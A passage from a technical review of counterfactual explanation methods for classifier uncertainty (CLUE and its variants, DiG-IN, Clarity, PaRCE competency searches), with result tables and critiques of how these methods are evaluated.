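| Low-entropy result, second start | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 4 | 0.15 | 27 |
| High-entropy result | 0.46, 0.46, 0.08 | tie of 4 and 9 | 0.92 | 17 |

The VAE narrows the gap slightly when it reconstructs the digit, which lowers the entropy by 0.08 nats before the search begins. With CLUE's weight of 0.032 on distance, the entropy-lowering loss starts at 0.76 (entropy) + 0.45 (weighted distance) = 1.21. Two searches from slightly different codes both lower this loss, but they resolve the digit's ambiguity in opposite ways. The first closes the loop and reaches 0.11 + 0.77 = 0.88. The second opens the loop fully and reaches 0.15 + 0.86 = 1.01.

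The entropy-raising search gains only 0.15 nats over the reconstruction, which justifies little extra distance. It widens the gap again, partly undoing the VAE's correction. A comparison with the reconstruction would show this widening, but a comparison with the original would show almost no change.

Closing the loop and widening the gap have opposite effects on the entropy, which suggests that the gap affects the classifier's confidence. But opening the loop all the way lowers the entropy again, so a wider gap does not always mean less confidence. The run also doesn't rule out that a side effect, such as a thicker stroke, contributes to the changes in entropy.

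### Several answers to one question

If one digit can become a confident 4 or a confident 9, a single result gives an incomplete picture of the ambiguity. Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *δ-CLUE*, run many searches within a fixed distance δ of the photograph's code. After each step, the algorithm checks how far the code has moved. If it has left the permitted ball, the algorithm pulls it straight back to the surface:

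z ← z₀ + δ(z − z₀)/‖z − z₀‖₂.

The searches start at different places in the ball, and the method keeps only results whose entropy is below a threshold. Ley and colleagues tested it on the eight most uncertain digits in the MNIST test set, with radii from 0.5 to 3.5. Searches that started in random directions found more classes than searches that started on the paths towards the nearest training examples of each class. For example, the searches could change one uncertain digit into either a confident 7 or a confident 9.

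The radius largely determines what the search finds. With a small radius, nearly all the results lay on the ball's surface, so the search would have gone farther without the limit, and each digit typically led to only one class. Larger radii gave lower entropy and more classes, but the images were less similar to the original. Adding CLUE's distance penalty inside the ball produced much closer images with somewhat higher entropy.

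Many of these results are near-duplicates. In a follow-up paper, *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021), the same researchers introduced ∇-CLUE, which optimises k codes together and rewards them for being different:

L(z₁, …, z_k) = (1/k) Σᵢ L(zᵢ) − λ_D D(z₁, …, z_k).

The diversity score D is the determinant of a matrix whose entry for codes i and j is 1/(1 + distance between them). For two codes a distance d apart, D equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)². It is 0 for identical codes, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.94 at a distance of 3, so it strongly discourages duplicates but increases little as distinct codes move further apart. The codes must start in different places, since identical codes would receive identical gradients and never separate.

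In tests with ten codes per digit, a larger λ_D also improved almost every other measure of diversity and raised the average entropy only slightly. ∇-CLUE needed fewer images than δ-CLUE to reach the same diversity. However, the reward can produce differences that have little to do with the classifier's uncertainty, such as a change of slant, as long as the entropy stays low.

The follow-up paper's other method, GLAM-CLUE, learns one shift θ that applies to a whole group, such as all uncertain 4s. Adding θ to the code of any uncertain 4 should produce a confident 4. Training moves the decoded images closer to their nearest confident examples and penalises large shifts, but does not optimise entropy directly. The best versions used CLUE's outputs as the confident examples.

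After training, GLAM-CLUE took 0.024 seconds per digit, compared with 4.68 for CLUE. Training took 17.6 seconds, plus the time to generate any CLUE outputs. The classifier still labelled 98% of the shifted digits as 4s, compared with 87% for CLUE, which does not favour any class. A shared shift shows well what uncertain 4s have in common, but it is less informative about one unusual 4 because every digit in the group receives the same change to its code.

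### Setting a target confidence

The methods so far make the entropy as low as the distance penalty or limit allows. Another option is to specify how confident the classifier should be and find the nearest input that meets the target. Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines*, developed this approach, which they call TRUST, for tables of data with two classes. It solves

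minimise d(x, x′) subject to |M(x′) − τ| ≤ ε,

where M is the probability of the desired class, τ the target and ε the tolerance. The target is a probability, but with two classes it also fixes the entropy: 0.69 nats at τ = 0.5 and 0.42 at τ = 0.85.

The experiments used a probabilistic Tsetlin machine as the classifier, which combines the votes of learned logical rules. The search used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial from the results of earlier ones and needs no gradients. Each search had 300 trials and a tolerance of 0.1. The table shows results averaged over ten starting cases per dataset. Distance is Euclidean, and stability is the share of slightly perturbed copies that keep the desired class.

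| Dataset | Target | Confidence reached | Distance | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 2 features | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Synthetic, 5 features | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Iris flowers | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Breast cancer survival | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

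On two datasets, higher confidence required a longer distance but gave much greater stability. On the five-feature dataset, the distances were practically equal. On the survival data, the more confident result was closer, but the search for 0.50 returned cases at 0.88, so this does not compare low confidence with high confidence.

With a smooth classifier and an exact search, a higher-confidence case could never be closer to the starting case than the nearest lower-confidence one. For example, a straight line from the starting case to a case at 0.85 must pass through 0.50 first. The exceptions in the table therefore come from incomplete searches, or from a rule-based classifier whose probability jumps when a feature crosses a threshold.

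An image search could also aim for a target entropy H* by minimising (H(G(z)) − H*)² plus a distance. This would stop an entropy-raising search from continuing past mild ambiguity to an unrecognisable image. It would not remove the plateau, because the gradient of the squared term still has the entropy gradient as a factor. Sampling methods also use set confidence levels, but they draw images from the whole latent space instead of near one photograph.

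A search can also set separate targets for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Sokol and colleagues first lower the epistemic part, to reach a region covered by the training data, and then the aleatoric part, to move away from where classes overlap. They measure both over a small neighbourhood around the candidate, so that the search does not accept an isolated point with unusually low uncertainty.

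### Searching without gradients

Gradient searches require a differentiable classifier and generator, and they fail when the gradient in either one shrinks towards zero, as *LeapFactual* (2025) also notes. An evolutionary search needs only the classifier's outputs. The search in *A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI* (Barbalau, Cosma and colleagues, 2020) starts with 50 random codes and keeps the ten whose images best match a chosen set of probabilities. It then makes two altered copies of each, keeps the best ten of the resulting 30 codes, and repeats. Each alteration is random but includes part of the previous successful change, which speeds up the search.

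They compared the evolutionary search with gradient descent, using a classifier of facial expressions and aiming for a confidence of over 95%. The evolutionary search succeeded in all 1,000 runs and gradient descent in 955. The evolutionary search took an average of 263 classifier calls and 0.12 seconds, compared with 378 calls and 3.77 seconds for gradient descent. In preliminary trials, the gradient shrank from about 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁸ within five iterations.

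The choice of loss may explain part of this difference. Both searches minimised the squared difference between predicted and desired probabilities. The gradient of that loss, like the entropy gradient, vanishes as the predicted probability of one class approaches 1, even if it is the wrong class. Cross-entropy to the desired class would have kept a strong gradient in that case.

The experiment also started from random codes and did not search near a real image. Adapting it would mean drawing the first 50 codes from around the photograph's own code and ranking by entropy. A distance penalty in the ranking would cause the same problem as before, because the penalty for a small alteration to a confident photograph would outweigh the gain in entropy. Limiting the search to a fixed radius would avoid this, since it could then select even tiny increases in entropy. Random alterations are also likely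 to become inefficient with diffusion models, whose codes contain thousands of numbers.

### GANs and diffusion models as generators

CLUE's loss works with any differentiable generator, but the choice of generator affects which images the search can reach. A GAN usually has no encoder, so the search has to get its starting code by inversion. In the facial expression experiments, the GAN's images were sharp when it was trained on the same data as the classifier, but unrealistic when the data differed. The VAE still worked with different data, and could even produce surprised faces when its training data contained none.

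Searching with an autoencoder is still usually better than searching the pixels directly. Pohland and Tomlin, who optimised their competency score rather than entropy, found that gradient descent on pixels or on the classifier's internal features was slow and often gave unrealistic images. They got more realistic images from reconstruction, gradient descent on the code, and a nearest-neighbour method in the latent space. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) likewise applies the procedure behind adversarial examples to the code instead of the pixels, and its version works with newer generators.

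A generator can also fill in selected parts of a photograph. Antorán and colleagues adapted an earlier method to do this, calling it U-FIDO. It learns which pixels to mask, and a generator replaces them with values predicted from the rest of the image. The loss is the entropy plus a penalty on the number of masked pixels. The other pixels stay unchanged, so there is no reconstruction error outside the mask. U-FIDO made smaller changes to MNIST digits than CLUE did, but nearly always reduced entropy less.

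For detailed colour photographs, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, search the inputs of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model. Their counterfactual search raises the log-probability of a target class, not entropy. It works as follows:

1. A captioning model describes the photograph, and an inversion procedure finds the initial noise and other inputs that reproduce it.
2. The program replaces the original class name in the caption with the target class, so that "a dog at the beach" becomes "a cat at the beach".
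3. Gradient descent adjusts the initial noise and the text inputs at every denoising step to raise the target probability and keep the image close to the original.

The gradient has to pass through at least 20 denoising steps, and storing all their intermediate results would take too much memory, so the program recomputes them when needed. It also averages the loss over random crops with added noise, because a change that works on only one version of the image is more likely to be adversarial.

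A segmentation model marks the main object, and the distance penalty applies only to the background, so a small dog on a beach can become a cat without changes to the beach. In a user study, participants rated 76.0% of the generated images as realistic, compared with 40.4% for an earlier diffusion method.

Replacing the log-probability with the entropy, or its negative, would turn DiG-IN into an entropy search. But the second step would have no clear equivalent, because entropy does not specify a target class. That step also makes DiG-IN's own results harder to interpret. It changes the image before the classifier has any influence, so some of the visible differences may reflect what Stable Diffusion associates with the word "cat".

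If an unusual background caused the low confidence, masking the object can also hide that cause, because the search then penalises background changes. Augustin and colleagues reversed the mask when they studied individual neurons that respond to backgrounds. Starting from one photograph of a fiddler crab, they raised a neuron's activation in one search and lowered it in another. The first search added sand and the second removed it. The crab barely changed, but the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly. This experiment optimised a neuron's activation rather than prediction entropy, but a pair of entropy searches has the same two-directional design.

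### Changing the classifier to remove plateaus

Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022) argue in *Clarity* that plateaus come from the generator as well as the softmax. An ordinary image classifier switches from one class to another somewhere among the unrealistic images between them. Few such images appear in the training data, so a VAE squeezes them into thin layers of its latent space. A search therefore crosses a wide area where the target probability is almost constant, then a very steep step, then another flat area. It may stop just after the step, where the target probability is already close to 1 but the image still looks wrong.

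To test this explanation, they moved gradually from the code of one digit to that of another and recorded the target probability from 50 separately trained classifiers. The curves were steep and sometimes had several peaks, which can trap a search. One search meant to turn a 3 into an 8 stayed near such a peak for more than 200 steps and returned an unrealistic image. Averaging an ensemble of these classifiers helped only marginally, because their probabilities all changed sharply within the same thin layer.

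Clarity is an ensemble of classifiers that take the VAE's code as input instead of the image, which makes the probability change more smoothly between classes. The search minimises a distance between codes plus the ensemble's average cross-entropy to a target class, rather than entropy. It is up to ten times faster because it uses the decoder only for the final image.

The evidence that the images are better comes mainly from comparing selected examples visually, and the researchers also chose the distance weights by eye. The new classifiers were slightly less accurate. In the 2024 version of the paper, Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues report 98% accuracy on MNIST for Clarity and 99% for an image classifier.

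The greater drawback is that Clarity explains only its own classifier. If a hospital wants to know why its existing model has low confidence in its prediction for a scan, Clarity would replace that model with one that has different decision boundaries and possibly different reasons for uncertainty. Smoother gradients are useful to someone building a new system, but Theobald and colleagues acknowledge that Clarity cannot be used to debug an outside classifier.

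### Choosing a distance and a stopping rule

Pixel distance is simple but does not match human judgements of similarity. Ley and colleagues found that moving a digit by as little as five pixels greatly increases its distance from the original, both in pixels and between codes in their VAE, although a person would see the same digit. Penalising either distance may therefore steer the search away from a harmless shift and towards a smaller but more meaningful change to a stroke.

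Distance between codes can still work better on complex images. Theobald and colleagues saw little difference between the two kinds of distance on MNIST, but distance between codes gave better results on photographs of faces, where the task was to change only the hair colour. Searches through an image classifier sometimes also changed the person's apparent gender or added make-up, and a reader could mistake these side effects for features the classifier uses.

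Stopping rules also differ. CLUE stops when progress slows, the evolutionary search when confidence passes 95%, and Clarity when the target probability reaches 99%. With two classes, the last two thresholds correspond to entropies of 0.20 and 0.06 nats. A stricter threshold pushes the search further from the photograph and makes exaggerated features more likely. Stopping when progress slows can leave two photographs at very different entropies, which makes their changes hard to compare.

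A fixed entropy threshold makes results more comparable but can hide failed searches. δ-CLUE, for example, discards every result whose entropy is too high. If 90 of 100 searches from one digit fail and the other ten all close the digit's loop, the ten remaining images alone suggest that the searches strongly agree. The number of failed searches shows how hard it was to find a confident image near that digit.

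## Experiments in which the cause of low confidence is known

A search may lower the entropy of an image of a 9 by closing its loop, but there is usually no independent record of why the classifier was unsure about the original image. Two research groups have therefore built test cases in which they knew part of the answer beforehand. Antorán and colleagues generated artificial digits from a model that also gives each digit's true class probabilities, so they could check whether a lower-entropy image was really less ambiguous. Pohland and Tomlin added known defects, such as noise, to images that a classifier handled well, and checked whether a search removed the defects.

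### Testing CLUE against a known source of ambiguity

MNIST gives each digit one label, but not the probability that the same strokes could belong to another digit. Antorán and colleagues got around this by treating a generative model as the true source of the data. Their test has four steps:

1. Train a generative model on real digits together with their labels. This ground-truth model can produce new labelled digits, and it can also give the probability of each label for any image.
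2. Produce an artificial dataset with it, and use that dataset to train a classifier and the VAE that CLUE searches.
3. Produce more artificial digits, pick those on which the classifier is uncertain, and run the search on them.
4. Pass each original digit and its altered version to the ground-truth model, and compare the label probabilities.

Suppose an artificial digit lies halfway between a 4 and a 9, and the classifier and the ground-truth model both give each class 50%, an entropy of 0.69 nats. One search closes the loop at the top of the digit, making it look more like a 9, and the entropy falls to 0.05 nats for the classifier and 0.10 for the ground-truth model. Another search adds faint pixel noise, which also lowers the classifier's entropy to 0.05 nats but leaves the ground-truth model's at 0.68. The first search removed 0.59 nats of real ambiguity and the second removed 0.01, a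 difference that can't be detected from the classifier's entropy alone.

This comparison works only for aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty depends on the classifier, so the ground-truth model cannot provide a true value for it, and Antorán and colleagues use the classifier's error instead. They compute the cross-entropy between the classifier's probabilities and the most likely label under the ground-truth model for the same image, and measure how far it falls. This measure is indirect, because the error also tends to fall when an ambiguous digit becomes a clear one.

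The artificial digits also have to be well formed, and random codes that fell in the gaps between clusters of digits would produce malformed ones. Antorán and colleagues therefore trained a second VAE on the codes of the first, and sampling through both produced much cleaner digits.

### The two baselines and the scores

Antorán and colleagues compared CLUE with two other methods. Local sensitivity analysis takes a single step in the direction that lowers the entropy fastest:

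x′ = x₀ − η∇ₓH(x₀),

where η is the size of the step. It uses no generator, and it relies on the entropy continuing to fall in a straight line from the starting image. On MNIST, the step changes pixels that are black in every digit, and the result is a noisy-looking image with low entropy.

U-FIDO, the masking method described earlier, fills each masked pixel with its average value given the rest of the image. It can therefore repair each set of masked pixels in only one way, whereas CLUE can search through many versions of a stroke.

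Each method has one setting that trades the amount of uncertainty removed against the size of the change. Antorán and colleagues tried a range of settings and kept the best compromise for each method. The score for a setting is

√((u² + d²)/2),

where u is the share of the removable uncertainty that remains and d is the distance moved as a share of the greatest distance. The largest values that either CLUE or U-FIDO reached define 100% for both quantities. A perfect method would score 0. A method that returned every image unchanged would have u = 1 and d = 0, and would score 0.71.

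In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is for epistemic uncertainty and the second is for aleatoric uncertainty. Lower numbers are better. The first four datasets contain tabular data about people or wines, not images. For law school grades and wine quality, the model predicts a number, and its uncertainty is measured by standard deviation instead of entropy.

| Dataset (number of inputs) | Local sensitivity | CLUE | U-FIDO |
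|---|---|---|---|
| Law school grades (4) | 0.70, 0.67 | 0.52, 0.64 | 0.36, 0.51 |
| Reoffending (7) | 0.71, 0.13 | 0.71, 0.18 | 0.71, 0.31 |
| Wine quality (11) | 0.69, 0.03 | 0.01, 0.14 | 0.22, 0.02 |
| Credit default (23) | 0.63, 0.50 | 0.52, 0.29 | 0.45, 0.63 |
| MNIST digits (784) | 0.66, 0.68 | 0.26, 0.27 | 0.38, 0.50 |

CLUE was clearly the best method on digits, where local sensitivity barely improved on leaving the images unchanged. But CLUE came first in only four of the ten comparisons overall. It lost to U-FIDO on both kinds of uncertainty about law school grades and on epistemic uncertainty about credit. It lost to local sensitivity on aleatoric uncertainty about reoffending, and to both methods on aleatoric uncertainty about wine. For epistemic uncertainty about reoffending, all three methods scored 0.71, no better than leaving the inputs unchanged.

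Antorán and colleagues attribute the pattern to the number of input features. U-FIDO can leave most features unchanged, which helps when there are few of them, but its results vary more as the number grows. They suggest that local sensitivity did well on the reoffending data because two of the seven features are enough for accurate predictions. They suspect that CLUE is less affected by the complexity of the input because it searches a compact code. The comparison included only one image dataset, so this explanation is plausible but not well tested.

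The score's equal weighting of uncertainty and distance is also a choice. A researcher who mainly wants to preserve the photograph might prefer U-FIDO because it changes the image less.

### How far to trust the artificial data

A second version of the test replaces distance with plausibility, measured by how much less likely the altered image is than the original under the ground-truth model. CLUE scored 0.27 and 0.15 on MNIST, compared with 0.45 and 0.52 for U-FIDO and about 0.7 for local sensitivity. Over all five datasets, CLUE was best in six comparisons and tied in one, although the count given in the paper's text is eight. This version does not penalise an altered image for being more likely than the original, so it would not detect a search that simply turned an odd digit into a typical one.

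Antorán and colleagues also ran the three methods on real digits, where they could measure only the classifier's own entropy.

| Method | Entropy removed (nats) | Distance to nearest training image |
|---|---|---|
| Local sensitivity | 0.60 | 6.9 |
| CLUE | 0.63 | 4.4 |
| U-FIDO | 0.41 | 4.9 |

Local sensitivity reduces the classifier's entropy nearly as much as CLUE and much more than U-FIDO, but it does far worse than both on the ground-truth test with artificial digits. A study that reported only the fall in the classifier's entropy could therefore have ranked a method that mostly fools the classifier above one that removes real ambiguity. Distance to the training images is some help in detecting this problem, since local sensitivity moved images furthest from them.

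CLUE's scores may be somewhat better than they would be on real handwriting, because a VAE produced the artificial digits and CLUE searches a VAE. Antorán and colleagues argue that VAEs are flexible enough for this to give CLUE little advantage, that the true uncertainty depends on the labels while CLUE's VAE models only the images, and that U-FIDO would benefit equally because it also uses a generative model. The last point is fair for the comparison with U-FIDO but doesn't apply to the comparison with local sensitivity, which uses no generative model. For MNIST, the ground-truth model and CLUE's VAE also had the same architecture, so CLUE's VAE was probably better suited to the artificial digits than it would be to real handwriting.

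The ground-truth model is also a neural network, so an altered image could mislead it in the same way as the classifier. Local sensitivity scored poorly, which suggests that this seldom happened with single-step changes, but the test does not rule it out for longer searches. The results are also averages over many digits, so they do not show whether any particular altered digit is less ambiguous.

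### Adding known defects to clear images

Pohland and Tomlin tested more directly whether an altered image reveals a particular cause of low confidence. They used two classifiers. One recognises types of terrain in a simulated lunar landscape, such as smooth ground or the inside of a crater, and the other seven German speed limits from 30 to 120 km/h. For each classifier, they assembled 600 low-scoring images, 100 for each of six causes: unfamiliar content, brightness, contrast, saturation, noise and pixelation.

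For the last five causes, they started with images that scored well and altered them until the score was low, so the defect they added is clearly the cause. Images with unfamiliar content have no high-scoring version for comparison. The unfamiliar content is astronauts and human-made structures in the lunar set and the 20 km/h sign in the speed-limit set, none of which appeared in training.

The objective in this experiment is the competency score mentioned earlier, not entropy. Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *PaRCE*, defined it as

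competency = p × D,

where p is the top probability and D is an estimate of the probability that the image comes from the same distribution as the training data. To obtain D, an autoencoder compresses and rebuilds the image, and the program measures the difference between the two versions. This difference is the reconstruction loss ℓ. For each class c, the program computes

D_c = 1 − Φ((ℓ − 2μ_c)/σ_c − z),

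where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the loss on held-out normal images of that class, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. D_c is close to 1 for a small loss and falls to 0.5 when the loss reaches 2μ_c + zσ_c. D is the average of these values weighted by the classifier's probabilities. The constant z makes the average score on held-out images match the classifier's accuracy.

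An image can have both low competency and low entropy. If p is 0.99 and D is 0.10, the competency score is only 0.099, but with five classes, a top probability of 0.99 means the entropy is at most 0.07 nats. Many of the lunar images are probably like this. When Pohland and Tomlin altered brightness, noise and similar properties in their earlier paper, the lunar classifier's top probability stayed near its maximum for most images, whatever its accuracy. They measured how often an image with a mild alteration, on which accuracy remained high, scored higher than one with a severe alteration. This happened about 57% of the time for the top probability, little better than chance, and 83% of the time for the competency score. On the speed signs, the figures were 80% and 87%. An entropy-lowering search would have had little entropy to remove from many damaged lunar images, but more from the signs.

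### Five ways to raise the score

Pohland and Tomlin compared five methods:

- **Image gradient descent** changes the pixels to raise the score, with a penalty on visible change.
- **Feature gradient descent** also changes the pixels, but penalises changes in the features that the classifier's last layer receives.
- **Reconstruction** passes the image through the autoencoder once, without any search.
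- **Latent gradient descent** starts from the image's latent code and adjusts it to raise the score, with a penalty on changes to the code.
- **Latent nearest neighbours** finds the closest code among those of the held-out normal images, and decodes that one instead.

A method succeeds on an image if the result scores above a set threshold. Perceptual distance uses a trained network to measure how different two images look, and is 0 for identical images. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of a set of images with those of a set of real images, here the held-out normal images. A lower FID suggests more realistic images.

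| Images | Lunar: success | Perceptual distance | FID | Signs: success | Perceptual distance | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged originals | 0% | 0 | 10.81 | 0% | 0 | 29.79 |
| Image gradient descent | 80.00% | 0.02 | 12.39 | 98.33% | 0.01 | 83.64 |
| Feature gradient descent | 81.33% | 0.13 | 10.97 | 95.83% | 0.02 | 80.11 |
| Reconstruction | 88.67% | 0.59 | 2.63 | 74.67% | 0.49 | 8.65 |
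| Latent gradient descent | 98.33% | 0.59 | 2.61 | 100.00% | 0.47 | 8.48 |

Latent nearest neighbours succeeded on 99.50% of the lunar images and 91.33% of the signs, with perceptual distances of 0.60 and 0.53.

The two pixel searches raised the score with barely visible changes, which generally did not correct the defect. The three methods that use the decoder changed the images far more and brought the FID well below that of the damaged originals. In Pohland and Tomlin's examples, these methods removed astronauts, darkened overexposed scenes, smoothed away noise and replaced the unfamiliar 2 on a 20 km/h sign with a digit the classifier knew.

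FID can be misleading. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) explains that adversarial changes can improve the standard FID, whereas a version based on a network trained to resist such changes penalises them. In Pohland and Tomlin's experiment, the reference images have no defects, so the FID improves when a defect disappears, even if the method also alters the crater or the number on the sign.

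A search can succeed by this definition without removing the defect. Pohland and Tomlin judged from examples whether the defect was removed, and did not count how often this happened. For five of the six causes, they had made the damaged picture from a clean one, so they could have measured removal directly. If a search undoes added brightness, for example, its result should be closer to the clean picture than the damaged picture was.

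### How much reconstruction achieves before the search

Reconstruction alone brought 532 of the 600 lunar images above the threshold, and latent gradient descent raised the number to 590. For the signs, the number rose from 448 to 600. Latent gradient descent starts from the reconstructed image, so most of its apparent success came from reconstruction. It stops as soon as the score passes the threshold, so it made almost no changes to images where reconstruction had succeeded. This would explain why the two methods have nearly identical perceptual distances and FIDs.

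The search still brought another 152 sign images over the threshold. But these counts do not show how much the search raised each image's score. Reconstruction might lift a score from 0.10 to 0.85, and the search might then add the last 0.05 needed to reach a threshold of 0.90. That image would be counted under the search even though reconstruction produced most of the increase.

A better report would split the change for each image. For entropy, the split is

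H(x₀) − H(x*) = [H(x₀) − H(G(z₀))] + [H(G(z₀)) − H(x*)],

where x₀ is the photograph, G(z₀) its reconstruction and x* the final image. The first bracket is the reconstruction part and the second is the search part. In the earlier invented run with a 9 that looked partly like a 4, the entropy fell by 0.73 nats in total, of which 0.08 came from reconstruction and 0.65 from the search.

The two parts can also have opposite signs. In the entropy-raising search from the same digit, reconstruction cancelled about half of the entropy increase from the search. A generator that smooths images in this way makes entropy-lowering searches look more effective than they are, and entropy-raising searches look less effective.

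In Antorán and colleagues' tests, the weakest VAEs removed much of the entropy of uncertain digits through reconstruction alone. As capacity increased, the reconstructions kept more of the original entropy, while the entropy after the search stayed about the same. The total reduction in entropy therefore barely changed, but more of it came from the search. The final images also became closer to the originals because they no longer contained reconstruction errors.

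CLUE's output can be misleading when its VAE has too little capacity. On some datasets, searching with such a VAE barely lowered the entropy, yet the altered inputs differed greatly from the originals. Antorán and colleagues found that CLUE needed larger latent codes to work properly on datasets with more inputs.

Ley and colleagues found the same effect when they varied the number of values in the code. Smaller codes gave blurrier digits with lower entropy. They also gave a greater variety of altered digits within the same search radius. Ley and colleagues attribute this variety to the VAE's failure to reproduce the original. Varied results therefore do not necessarily show that the classifier gives substantial probability to many alternatives for the digit.

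### When the generator also sets the score

Another difficulty with the competency experiment is that the same autoencoder makes the altered images and helps to score them, and it can probably rebuild its own images easily.

Suppose a noisy lunar image has p = 0.99 and D = 0.10, so its score is 0.099. If the classifier became completely certain, the score would rise only to 0.100, whereas if D rose to 1, it would rise to 0.99. Reconstruction could achieve nearly all of that increase without changing the classifier's probabilities. Latent gradient descent would also tend to make the image easier to rebuild, since that is almost the only way to raise such a score.

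The same held-out normal images set the scale for D, supply the codes for latent nearest neighbours, and serve as the reference for FID. A decoded version of one of these images should score well on both competency and FID, whether or not it reveals anything about the damaged picture.

Pohland and Tomlin gave the autoencoder's encoder the same architecture as the classifier and trained it on the same images, so that a high reconstruction loss would suggest that the classifier's features represent the image poorly. The score also predicts accuracy well on damaged images, as the earlier comparison with top probability showed. But a score that predicts errors well on ordinary images can stop being useful once a search optimises it, particularly if the search directly controls one of the score's components.

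The results would be easier to interpret if p, D and the entropy were reported separately for the original, the reconstruction and the final image. If only D changes, the classifier has not become more confident. It would also help to calculate D for the final images with a second autoencoder, trained separately, so that an image could not score well just because it suits the autoencoder that made it.

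A more basic limit is that the reconstructed image depends on the autoencoder and the photograph but not on the classifier's answer. The autoencoder would still remove noise from a lunar photograph even if noise did not affect the classifier. The difference between the photograph and its reconstruction shows how the photograph departs from the training data, but it explains the classifier's low confidence only if separate evidence shows that this departure affects the classifier. Pohland and Tomlin had such evidence about accuracy, because they chose alterations they knew caused errors.

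### Can the altered images help someone name the cause?

Pohland and Tomlin also tested whether a language model could use the altered images to identify the defect. They used LLaMA 3.2, an open model from 2024 with 11 billion parameters, which is much weaker than current models. In one condition the model received only the damaged image, and in the other it received that image next to its altered version. The prompt described the classifier's training data and asked for a one-sentence explanation of the low confidence. Pohland and Tomlin then judged by hand whether each explanation named the correct cause.

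The table shows the percentage of correct explanations, with 100 images per cause. The altered images here come from latent gradient descent.

| Cause | Lunar: damaged image only | Lunar: both images | Signs: damaged image only | Signs: both images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar content | 8 | 25 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | 1 | 10 | 4 | 21 |
| Contrast | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Saturation | 1 | 14 | 0 | 12 |
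| Noise | 6 | 73 | 10 | 64 |
| Pixelation | 91 | 85 | 98 | 81 |
| Average | 18.8 | 35.8 | 19.0 | 29.8 |

The average accuracy rose from about a fifth to about a third, which Pohland and Tomlin describe as a great improvement. Most of the gain came from noise, which accounted for about 11 of the 17 percentage points gained on the lunar images. The altered images hardly helped with contrast and did not help at all with the unfamiliar 20 km/h sign.

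Without an altered image, the model probably scored high on pixelation because it gave that answer too often. In several published examples, it answered pixelation or poor resolution when the real defect was brightness or noise. A model that always answered "pixelation" would have been right on a sixth of the images (16.7%), so averages of 18.8% and 19.0% are barely better. The altered image seems to have made the model give this answer less often, which would explain why accuracy rose on noise and fell on pixelation.

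The latent search raised more scores above the threshold, but in this test it did not make the defects noticeably easier to name than plain reconstruction did. All the differences are small. Explanations based on reconstructions were correct for 34.7% of the lunar images and 30.8% of the signs, and those based on latent nearest neighbours were correct for 37.2% and 29.2%.

Some explanations were wrong in ways that would matter to a user. In one example, the model's explanation for an oversaturated image was a small blue object, which Pohland and Tomlin classify as a hallucination. Other explanations reversed the cause, for instance by citing low contrast when the contrast was too high. The two images may show that contrast has changed, but a reader still has to tell whether it increased or decreased.

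Pohland and Tomlin then trained the language model further on 3,000 damaged images with the correct explanations. Its accuracy on the damaged images alone rose to 98.2% for the lunar set and 99.8% for the signs. Adding altered images lowered the lunar figure slightly, to between 95.7% and 96.7%. The defects were therefore visible in the original images, and a model that had been given the possible causes could identify them without the altered images. The altered images were most useful when the model had not been given the possible causes, which is the more realistic situation.

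### What planted causes can and cannot test

Planting a known cause is a good way to test whether a method can find a real problem. If a search can't undo heavy noise that lowered the score, it is unlikely to explain subtler cases. The test is weaker at detecting false explanations. In these experiments, every difference from the training images also lowered competency, so a method could do well by making every image look typical, without using the classifier at all.

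To test whether the search responds to the classifier or merely restores typical images, a researcher could train a second classifier on images of widely varying brightness, so that brightness no longer affected its confidence. With the generator unchanged, the search should stop correcting brightness if it responds to the classifier and continue if it merely restores typical images. A researcher could also give an image two defects, only one of which affects the classifier.

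*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) tests three methods on FakeMNIST, a dataset in which the relevant pixels are known to be in the top-left corner of the image. One method changed only those pixels, while the other two made more scattered changes. The images from the first method also worked better on a second classifier. These searches aimed to change the predicted class, not the entropy, but the same design could test an entropy search. If the search altered the shape of the digit instead of the corner, the alteration would not explain the classifier's uncertainty.

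The planted defects also cover mainly one kind of uncertainty, because noise, extreme brightness and astronauts all make an image unfamiliar. A digit that lies between a 4 and a 9, by contrast, may be ordinary handwriting and still be ambiguous. There is no particular reason to expect an autoencoder to resolve that ambiguity, so the success rate of reconstruction may not be as high on ambiguous images as it is on unfamiliar ones. CLUE's test with artificial digits is better evidence for ambiguous images.

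### From digits and road signs to natural photographs

These experiments used small grey digits, simulated terrain and cropped road signs. A modest generator can learn most of the variation in such images, and a person can easily see what has changed. Ley and colleagues wrote that fully testing CLUE and its extensions would require CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of face photographs, and left that to future work. Pohland and Tomlin also call for more varied and complex datasets.

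Reconstruction may behave quite differently with natural photographs. An autoencoder trained only on clean lunar scenes removes noise because it never learned to reproduce it. A large diffusion model's training photographs include grainy, dark and overexposed ones, and good inversion methods can copy such images almost exactly. Its reconstruction would probably keep the defect, so the search would have to find and remove it. Plain reconstruction could then succeed far less often, and it is not known whether a search would make up the difference.

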